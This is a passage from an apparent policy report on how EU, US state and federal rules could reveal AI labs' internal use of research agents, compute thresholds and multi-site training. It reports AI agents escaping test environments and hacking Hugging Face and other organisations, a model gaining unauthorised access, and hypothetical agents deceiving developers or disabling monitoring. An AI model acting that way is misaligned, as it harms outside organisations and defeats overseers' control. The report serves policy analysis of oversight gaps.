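In practice, whether a lab has to notify may depend on what it plans to do with the model. In its guidelines, the European Commission expected notices from companies training a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market". A lab that planned to sell its model would therefore have to notify before training, even if it then used the model internally for a year. But if the lab planned only to use the model internally, it would probably conclude that it owed no notice, and the Commission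 would not learn of the model from a filing.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The most direct EU questions about internal acceleration are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in another adequate way. Signatories give the AI Office a Model Report for each systemic-risk model, and Pistillo highlights two of the requirements for that report.

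Measure 7.1 requires the company to describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate models. Measure 7.3 requires a high-level description of the techniques and assets, including other AI models and systems, that the company plans to use to develop the model further in the next six months. The second requirement might reveal an unreleased model. If a lab planned to use a private research model to improve its commercial model, it should say so in its report on the commercial model.

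The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk that signatories must assess. But a lab might have a model that can run experiments and still rarely use it for research, so the questions about use are closer to what a government would need to know.

Successive reports could show a real change if, for example, one described a model that helps engineers write code and the next described a model that designs and runs most of the lab's experiments. But under the two measures, companies do not have to report the number of agents, their share of the research or their effect on its speed. A company could truthfully write in both reports that it "uses the model widely in research and development". The AI Office would then have to press for details.

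### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models, and order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission asked how labs prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of models after release. It also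 asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not mention training compute or the use of models in a lab's own research.

Security incidents have since taken up much of the AI Office's attention. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them requests for information. Legal experts disputed whether the Act applied, which is the difficulty Article 2(8) raises. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarising a New York Times article, notes that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

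In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, changes to the companies' safety practices, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such investigations may produce the first official view on how far the Act applies to a lab's work before it releases a model.

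The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the responsible unit had 36 people in July. That is roughly one official per model if tens of models pass the threshold, as Bertuzzi expected in April. Eight think tanks have called for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

Staff numbers matter because the Commission depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter, which Uuk also summarises, three civil society groups object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and urge the EU to develop ways to verify claims about compute use. The power to evaluate a model would help little with this, because tests on a finished model can show what it can do, but not how many operations went into it or whether agents designed its training.

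People inside the lab could answer those questions. The Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). An engineer who had watched agents take over a lab's experiments could tell the AI Office before any notice was due.

The office is already following the automation of AI research in general terms. On 16 November it included the topic in a review of recent technological developments that it presented to the Act's Advisory Forum. It could ask individual labs about it in its next requests for information, at least for models that the Act clearly covers.

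## What must labs tell California and other states about internal use?

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's duties cover a model that a lab never offers to anyone. California's SB 53 is clearer on this point because it explicitly mentions internal use. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. No other rule now in force in the United States comes as close to covering internal acceleration. But the summaries cover risk rather than the speed of a lab's progress, and each lab has a lot of control over what goes into them.

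### A threshold without a compute report

SB 53 uses a compute threshold to decide which companies it covers, but it doesn't require them to report their compute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. It doesn't have to tell the state how many operations it has used or that it has passed 10^26.

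California counts all these stages toward one total, so it avoids the gap in the proposed US rule, which might have treated pre-training and reinforcement learning as separate runs. But the list includes only work on the model itself. It leaves out experiments whose results guide the training, as well as inference by research agents, and it does not mention synthetic data, which the EU counts.

The main duties on internal use apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates (companies under common control) had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small lab inside a large technology company would therefore qualify, but an independent lab might not. Suppose investors give a new company $5 billion to build an automated AI researcher, and it sells nothing while it works. It could train a model with 10^27 operations and use it for research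 for years without having to send California an internal-use summary.

The threshold can also exclude the model that does the research. A lab might distil its largest model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, then use thousands of copies of it as research agents. If training the smaller model took 5 × 10^25 operations, it would probably not be a frontier model, since the lab trained a new model instead of modifying the old one. It would then fall outside the duty to send summaries, which covers only frontier models.

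### The internal-use summary

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" they make of the catastrophic risk from using their frontier models inside the company. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. The law does not define "reasonable" or require the office to agree to the schedule. If a yearly schedule counted as reasonable, a lab that reported each January could automate most of its research in February and not tell the state until the following January.

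The law doesn't list the assessments a lab must carry out or set any minimum content for a summary. Read on its own, the duty would require nothing from a lab that had assessed nothing. When a lab does make an assessment, its subject is "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

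- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The list of catastrophic risks does not include faster AI research. If agents cut the time a lab needs to produce a better model from twelve months to four, the lab does not have to treat that speedup as a catastrophic risk in itself.

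A lab could still connect the two, because the definition covers developing a model as well as using it. A lab whose agents edit its training code might reasonably ask whether those agents could plant a flaw that lets the next model escape control. To answer properly, it would have to consider how many agents it runs, what they can change and how closely staff check their work. An official who read that assessment would learn a great deal about how far the lab had automated its research.

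But the state receives only a summary. Suppose agents design 10% of a lab's experiments in January and 90% in October, and the lab concludes both times that its controls make an escape unlikely. Both summaries could truthfully report that conclusion without mentioning the agents' share of the work.

### What labs have to publish

SB 53 also requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and to follow it. Two of the ten required topics concern internal use. The lab must describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". It must also describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. Because the lab must follow what it publishes, it can't easily avoid the summaries by never making an assessment.

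The law doesn't define extensive internal use, so labs can choose when to start their reviews. One might start when a few hundred staff begin using a model, and another only when the model runs most of the lab's experiments. Labs also set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law doesn't require a threshold for the ability to automate AI research, but if a lab adopts one, a model that reaches it could trigger an assessment, and therefore a summary.

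Changes to a framework may be more informative than the framework itself. A lab that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a lab relaxed its review of internal models because staff could no longer keep up with the agents' work, the public would see the new rule and the lab's stated reason. The lab may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it generally has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and it must keep the full text for five years.

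The other public document, the transparency report, is due only when a developer "deploys" a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, but giving outsiders access mainly to help develop or evaluate it doesn't count. A lab could therefore use a model in its own research for a year before it had to publish a report. The report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts, and large developers must also include summaries of risk assessments. It does not have to state the training compute or how much of the development work AI systems did.

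SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban gives officials some reason to trust the summaries, but it doesn't cover research speed as such. If a lab wrongly told reporters that its staff still designed most of its experiments, the state would have to show that the claim was misleading about catastrophic risk or about the framework.

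Only California's Attorney General can sue for these violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for each one. For a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under the EU AI Act.

### Incident reports

All frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state must ask on its reporting form whether the incident was associated with internal use.

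Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: a breach of a model's weights that results in death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, and the most relevant to research agents, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that secretly switched off the monitoring of its own experiments might qualify, and officials could learn from the report that the lab was letting agents run experiments. A lab whose agents behaved well would have no such incident to report, however much research they did.

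SB 53's reporting duty proved narrow in its first year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, but the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The article adds that the law also didn't cover incidents disclosed later at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

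KQED, a public broadcaster, attributed the gap to the law's requirement of death, injury or catastrophic harm, and to an exclusion for the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute differs slightly on both points. A deception incident requires no injury, and the exclusion covers only deception incidents, in evaluations designed to elicit the deception. Even so, a lab's agents can break into other companies' systems without the lab having to report it to California. Officials are unlikely to learn about research agents' ordinary work through a reporting channel that doesn't cover events like these.

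In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*. The state's recommendations followed in November and include wider incident reporting and transparency into automated AI research, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

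### What the state does with the filings

The California Office of Emergency Services' page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. The page gives no figures for 2026, and the office does not appear to have said publicly how many summaries it has received or which labs sent them.

The office's first annual report may not settle this. From 1 January 2027, the office must report yearly on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and combined form, but the law does not require it to include anything about internal-use summaries, not even their number. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, and within the office only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

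Confidential summaries could still reveal acceleration to the state. Confidentiality could even help, since a lab may describe its research more frankly if competitors can't read the filing. But SB 53 gives the office few express duties or powers over the summaries. The law requires the office to review developers' incident reports and allows it to send them to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but it sets no similar duty or express permission for summaries. It also doesn't expressly authorise the office to demand the assessment behind a summary, inspect a lab's logs or send follow-up questions. The US Commerce Department's proposed rule would have let officials ask such questions after receiving a much less detailed notice.

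*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. For internal use, the law relies much more on trusting companies than on checking their claims. It doesn't require labs to hire outside auditors. Mission Local points out that much of the research into the recent hacks came from outside groups that OpenAI had chosen to let in.

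The Attorney General can investigate separately, as he did after the Hugging Face attack, and in November he sued OpenAI. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and claims that weak safeguards led to the attack (CalMatters, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). A lawsuit can reveal internal records, including records of how a lab uses its agents. But this one followed a hack that was already public, and an undisclosed speedup in research would give the Attorney General no similar reason to investigate.

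By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to update the definitions that determine who the law covers, which are those of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. It has to consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. A better threshold might cover the start-up with no revenue or the distilled research model, but it would not change what a summary has to contain.

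### Who can speak up

An employee may know about acceleration long before it appears in any filing. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports certain concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

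The law protects covered employees who report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

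The definition might well exclude an engineer who supervises research agents. It would cover a colleague who writes the lab's risk assessments, but that colleague would still need reasonable cause to believe there was a danger or a violation. A threefold increase in the speed of the lab's research is neither a danger nor a violation. The report would have a stronger basis if the employee could show that the lab had skipped a review its framework promised, or had misdescribed its safeguards in a summary.

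Other staff have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations, and SB 53 leaves that law in place. Unlike the summary duty, the special protections apply to dangers from any foundation model at a frontier developer, so a covered employee could report a danger from a distilled research model even if it took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

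### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of SB 53, including the 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue test and the definition of catastrophic risk. Illinois's SB 315 also copies much of SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later. Both states will require internal-use summaries, so a large lab may soon send similar documents to three state governments.

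| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Who decides on a schedule other than quarterly | The developer | The developer asks and the office must agree | The developer proposes and the agency apparently must agree |
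| Express power to add reporting requirements | No | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Its own whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |

New York's regulator will have more discretion than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the regulator can refuse a reporting schedule it considers too slow and may share summaries with other government bodies. It can also consider additional reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. It could arguably use this power to ask every large developer what share of its experiments AI agents design, without a new law. A lab might object that research speed has too little to do with catastrophic risk, and the regulator would then have to defend the connection.

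The act's geographical limit could matter more, because the act applies only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State. If a lab trained a research model in Texas and only its staff in California used it, the lab could argue that the act didn't cover the model until its release. That argument would be much weaker if researchers in a New York office also used the model.

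The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement must give the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. It doesn't have to cover compute or internal use, although the office can specify further information for the form.

Illinois has the strictest checks. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor examines whether the lab complies with the section containing the framework duties and the internal-use summaries. The lab must provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can require the auditor to read it on the premises and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and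 the lab cannot make payment depend on the result.

An auditor could therefore compare a summary with the full assessment behind it, which California officials have no express power to do. If a lab's framework promised a review before extensive internal use, the auditor could also check when that use began and whether the review came first. That would probably require examining records of what the lab's agents were doing.

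Less of this would reach the government. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the lab must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. The state is entitled only to a redacted version. The report must cover compliance, any material deviations and the lab's internal controls. An auditor who saw that agents had taken over most of the lab's experiments would not have to mention it if the lab had followed its own framework.

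A federal standard could also displace some of these duties. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois will let developers comply by meeting federal requirements that the state designates as equivalent. The conditions for designation cover incident reports, risk mitigation and independent audits, but not internal-use summaries. Depending on how the state applies these conditions, a lab might be able to satisfy Illinois law by following a federal standard that doesn't require it to report on internal use.

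## Would cloud customer checks or cluster reports catch training that is spread out?

The state laws rely on what a lab reports about itself. A cloud company that rents chips to the lab has its own records of how many it supplied and for how long, so it could give a government a second account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies report some AI training, but only by foreign customers. A lab that uses its own data centres has no cloud company to report on it. A cloud company also sees only the part of a job that runs on its own machines, so it may not see the full size of a job that a lab spreads over several sites.

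### What cloud companies would have had to report

The proposal applied to US companies selling "infrastructure as a service", which is rented computing on which customers run software they choose. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that about 25 companies sold it directly. The total could have reached 1,837 if every US telecommunications reseller also resold computing.

Each provider would have had to collect every new customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, then verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreign individual who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. It could have skipped verification for an account opened by a US person, unless a foreign owner later joined or the customer resold the account abroad. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers run similar checks.

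Under a separate duty, a provider would have had to report to the department within 15 days of a deal with a foreign person that "results or could result in" the training of a large AI model that could aid malicious cyber activity. The duty would have applied if the provider knew about the training or knew it was highly probable. The department left the technical definition of such a model to later rules, and said the definition might include a threshold for pre-training compute.

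The provider's report had to include:

- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- its expected start and completion dates
- the main type of AI chip used
- how the model's weights were protected, and any serious security breaches in the previous four years

This was more than the Bureau later proposed to require in AI developers' own quarterly notices, which did not have to give a number of operations. It could also have arrived sooner, because the 15 days ran from the deal and a lab usually signs a contract for chips before it starts training on them. Officials could then have asked the provider for more information on national security concerns, and the provider would have had another 15 days to answer. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was higher, so a provider that failed to report a $500 million contract could have faced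 a penalty of $1 billion.

The words "could result in" might have covered some work other than training. A foreign lab that leased 50,000 chips to run research agents could also have trained a large model on them. If the provider knew that such training was likely, it might have had to report the lease. But the report was only required to describe the customer and a training run, so it would have had no obvious place for the agents.

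### What replaced the proposal

The proposal based its identity checks on Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 and its training reports on the 2023 order on AI, which has since been revoked. A March 2026 notice on govinfo, the government's publications site, still lists the 2021 order among the steps taken against foreign cyberattacks. The department could therefore still adopt the identity checks, but it would need another legal basis for the training reports. It does not appear to have finalised either.

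Congress and the department have since focused more narrowly on Chinese companies renting advanced chips that US export controls stop them from buying. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau require licences for remote access to controlled chips. The Bureau did not regard cloud computing as an export at the time, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the bill then went to the Senate's banking committee. It does not appear to have become law.

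Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. It would allow but not require cloud companies to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), a story from the news agency IANS.

In January 2026, without waiting for Congress, the department published a chip export rule in the Federal Register that made customer checks a condition of some licences. The buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users, and the applicant must list any remote users who are based in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are headquartered there.

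A broader rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk restrictions on future exports.

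"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The cluster threshold in the Bureau's proposed reporting rule was about 101,000 of the same chips. No federal rule requires an American lab to report a cluster of any size, although US rules now address a Chinese company's use of fewer than a thousand chips abroad.

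### American labs and labs with their own data centres

Even if the January 2024 proposal had become law, it would have revealed very little about the leading American labs. A US lab that rented 100,000 chips from a US cloud company would have been a domestic customer, so the provider would not have had to verify its identity or report its training, however large the run. The main exception was work for foreign clients, because the proposal also covered deals "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person. An American company that agreed to train a large model for a French one would have had to report the run.

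So the government could have learned more about a lab in Paris that rented American chips than about one in San Francisco. This made sense for a rule against foreign cyberattacks, but a rule for detecting internal acceleration would also need to cover the United States, where several of the most advanced labs are based.

The proposed customer checks would not have covered a company training a model on its own chips, because they depended on a deal between a cloud provider and a customer. Google and Meta both run large data centres for their own AI work. The separate proposal for quarterly notices would have required them to report large clusters and training runs, but it would have relied on the companies' own accounts.

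Even when a lab owns its data centre, chip makers know how many chips they shipped and the power company knows how much electricity it supplied. The November rule gives the federal government a little of this information. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying companies with US headquarters as long as the exporter reports the transaction. If an American lab built a data centre in Malaysia, the government could therefore learn about the chips from someone other than the lab, but the report would not reveal what the lab used them for.

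### Cloud companies as intermediaries

The 2024 proposal was a limited version of a wider idea. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that compute providers should act as intermediaries between governments and AI companies. Governments already use other businesses this way. Banks check customers' identities and help stop illicit payments, and airlines keep passenger records and refuse boarding to people who break certain rules.

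Under their scheme, a provider would help protect models from theft, keep records of customers' computing, verify what customers told regulators, and cut off customers that broke the law. Record-keeping and verification matter most here. If a lab told the government that it had used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model, its provider could check whether the lab had rented enough chip time for that many operations or for ten times as many.

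Heim and colleagues wanted to close both gaps in the US proposal. They recommended that providers also record and validate domestic customers' computing once it reached the scale of frontier AI. They counted a company that supplies its own computing as a provider, so that a lab could not avoid the rules by calling its use internal.

Extending the duty to these companies would bring them within the law, but the check would not be independent, because one division of the company would be reporting on another. Close commercial ties between a provider and a lab also weaken the check, though less severely. Heim and colleagues point out that OpenAI has worked closely with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. A provider that has invested in a lab, or gets a large share of its revenue from it, has a reason to interpret doubtful records in the lab's favour.

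The export rules of 2026 have since given data centre operators part of this role, but only for customers with links to certain countries. An operator now has to know where a customer's parent company is based and how much computing the customer uses. Extending the rules to American labs would be much harder politically than technically, since operators need similar records to bill any customer.

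### What a provider can see

A provider knows what type of chips a customer rented, how many, and for how many hours. It can usually also measure how much power the machines draw and how much data moves between them. Heim and colleagues thought that providers could probably use this information to calculate how much compute a job took and to classify some jobs by type, such as large-scale training or inference, without reading the customer's code or data.

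A lab's total computing for a quarter can be the same whether it does one large run or thousands of small experiments, but more detailed measurements would probably distinguish the two. In a large run, thousands of chips start together, work at a steady rate for weeks and exchange data at regular intervals. In small experiments, groups of chips start and stop at different times and have little reason to communicate with other groups. The load from inference rises and falls with the number of requests. A provider that recorded these patterns could tell the government that a lab had moved much of its computing from one large run to thousands of small ones.

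That would be useful evidence, but it would not reveal who designed the experiments. A trial uses the chips in the same way whether an agent or a person launched it. Thousands of jobs starting at three in the morning might suggest that agents launched them, but researchers have long used simple scripts to queue jobs overnight.

The research agents' inference might give a better clue. Customer requests come from many places outside the data centre, while most requests from research agents come from the lab's own machines. If the internal share of a lab's inference rose from 10% to 60% in six months, a regulator would have good reason to ask why. The cause might not be automated research, since labs also use models internally to generate training data and to grade other models' answers.

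Heim and colleagues concluded that a cloud provider could not verify what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to code and data. Without that access, a provider also couldn't verify whether an agent or a person chose the next experiment. Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to process data that the provider can't read, would eventually let customers prove such details without revealing them. They also listed classifying jobs reliably, even when a customer tries to mislead the provider, as an unsolved problem.

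### One run across several sites

Distributed training means training one model on machines in several places or under several providers. Distributing the training makes little difference under a law that counts cumulative training compute. Neither the EU's threshold nor California's depends on where the chips are. If a lab uses 3 × 10^25 operations at each of four sites to train one model, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which exceeds both thresholds. The lab has to add up the total itself, and it has the information to do so.

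A rule that relies on providers could miss the same run. If the four sites belonged to four cloud companies, each would see only 3 × 10^25 operations. If the reporting threshold were 10^26, each company might not know it had anything to report. The January 2024 proposal did not explain how providers should treat a shared run. It also did not count a US cloud company's foreign subsidiary as a US provider, so the part of a run done in Europe or Asia could have fallen outside the rule.

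Identity checks would help. If every provider reported large customers at a lower threshold, such as 10^25 operations, and identified them in the same way, officials could add up the four reports themselves and learn how much computing the lab had rented. They would still have to ask whether it was for one model or four. Providers abroad would also need to take part. Heim and colleagues thought their scheme would depend on adoption by many countries, because AI companies could otherwise move their work to places with weaker oversight.

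No law adds together the compute from training runs for unrelated models. If the lab trains four such models with 3 × 10^25 operations each, every one is above the EU threshold but below California's. Research experiments are usually separate, smaller runs too. Doing separate runs at four sites instead of one doesn't change their legal position.

Some training methods seem to fall between the two cases. Each site trains its own copy of a model, and the lab periodically combines the copies by averaging the changes to their parameters. The four copies differ slightly during training, but the lab is using them to produce one model. The EU guidelines cover this fairly clearly, because they count the training of any model whose parameters the lab merges into the final one. California's law has no similar passage, but the natural reading is still that all four copies contributed to training a single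 model.

### When linked sites count as one cluster

Distance is a bigger problem for cluster rules, because they have to define where a cluster ends. The Bureau's proposed reporting rule relied on its networking test of 300 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), regardless of where the machines were.

Two sites 100 kilometres apart might each have 60,000 H100s. Each site's peak speed would be 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, below the threshold of 10^20, but their combined speed would be 1.2 × 10^20. Suppose a 10,000 Gbit/s fibre line connects them. If an official compared the whole line's capacity with the 300 Gbit/s test, the sites would form one cluster and the owner would have to report it. But if each machine holds eight chips, 7,500 machines at each site would share the line, leaving about 1.3 Gbit/s for each. If the official compared that figure with the test instead, the sites would be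 two clusters, and neither would be large enough to report.

A training run of more than 10^26 operations on the two sites would have required a notice in any case. The definition would have mattered most if the lab used both sites for experiments or research agents, because then the cluster report might have been the only report required.

The November 2026 rule defines the connection by what the sites do together. According to Morrison Foerster, it adds up computing across "linked data centers", meaning sites connected so that they can pool their machines, divide work and hold copies of the same data, much as a single facility would. The two sites in the example would probably qualify if the owner ran them as one system, whatever the speed of the line. This test suits AI research better, because such research often doesn't need a fast connection between sites. For now, the rule applies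 only to computing for companies based in China and the other listed places.

### How well does multi-site training work?

A test based on network speed would be more reliable if training always required very fast links. In ordinary training across two sites, the machines have to combine their results after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, one full set of updates is 1.6 × 10^12 bits, or 1,600 gigabits. If a step takes ten seconds, each site has to send at least 160 Gbit/s to keep up.

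The load falls sharply if the sites combine their work less often. With one exchange every 100 steps, or every 1,000 seconds, the average load is 1.6 Gbit/s. On a 4 Gbit/s line, each exchange would take 400 seconds. If the chips sat idle during that time, the lab would lose 400 of every 1,400 seconds, or about 29% of its computing time. It would lose much less if the chips kept training while the data moved. However, less frequent exchanges could let the copies of the model drift apart and make the final model worse.

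Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that this risk was manageable, at least for small models. Across eight groups of machines, their method, DiLoCo, performed as well as ordinary training while sending 500 times less data. Streaming DiLoCo, a version they published in January 2025, sends the updates in pieces while training continues. It cut the peak bandwidth needed about 100-fold for models with billions of parameters, with similar quality.

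Several groups have since trained models across distant sites outside the laboratory. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. The chips spent 83% of the time computing when the machines were spread around the world, compared with 96% when all were in the United States. In 2026 Google DeepMind reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 Gbit/s. The same year, a group of volunteers and companies trained Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

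These runs were small compared with the laws' thresholds. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, calculated from its parameter and token counts, which is roughly a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. The runs show that training over slow links can work, but not how much efficiency a lab would lose in a run of 10^26 operations. The largest companies don't have to rely on slow links, though. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across several data centres connected by its own network.

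Research agents depend even less on the connection between sites. Each copy of an agent can work separately, and what it sends to the others is mostly text and code. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces only a few hundred bytes a second, so a thousand agents could share their output over an ordinary office connection. A lab could run its agents at ten sites that would not count as a single cluster under a definition based on fast networking.

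## How much of a lab's computing is never reported as training?

The best public estimates suggest that most of a lab's computing is never reported as training. Compute rules count the operations that go into particular models, but in 2024 the final training runs of OpenAI's released models accounted for only about 7% of the company's spending on computing. Experiments and other research accounted for about two-thirds, and inference for the rest. Some of that research might still count toward a legal threshold, but none of the rules requires a lab to report how it divides its chips among these uses.

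### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI based its estimate on press reports about OpenAI's finances. OpenAI owned few chips in 2024, so its cloud bills covered nearly all of its computing. The reports put training at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion and research at $1 billion. The research figure was only part of the real cost, because OpenAI's accounts spread that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings the full research cost to $2 billion. It isn't known how OpenAI separates research from training, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

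Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion paid for final runs. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the rental price. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the run at 90 to 165 days and the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The extremes are:

40,000 × 90 × 24 × $1.50 ≈ $130 million

100,000 × 165 × 24 × $3 ≈ $1.2 billion

The true cost is unlikely to be near either figure, since all three inputs would have to be low or all three high. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it into a cost. Its range for GPT-4o was 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 operations. For the video model Sora Turbo, the top of the range was a hundred times the bottom. All the final runs together came to about $500 million, or 10% of R&D spending.

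The totals are uncertain too. They come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection, and they presumably leave out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI models in its own products. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on Epoch AI's accounting assumption. If the $1 billion was the full cost of research, R&D spending was $4 billion and final runs accounted for about 12% of it. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the share was about 8%. Even if the final runs cost twice as much as Epoch AI thought, about 80% of R&D spending went on something else.

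Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. Both disclosed their R&D computing costs when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those costs with estimates for the companies' published models.

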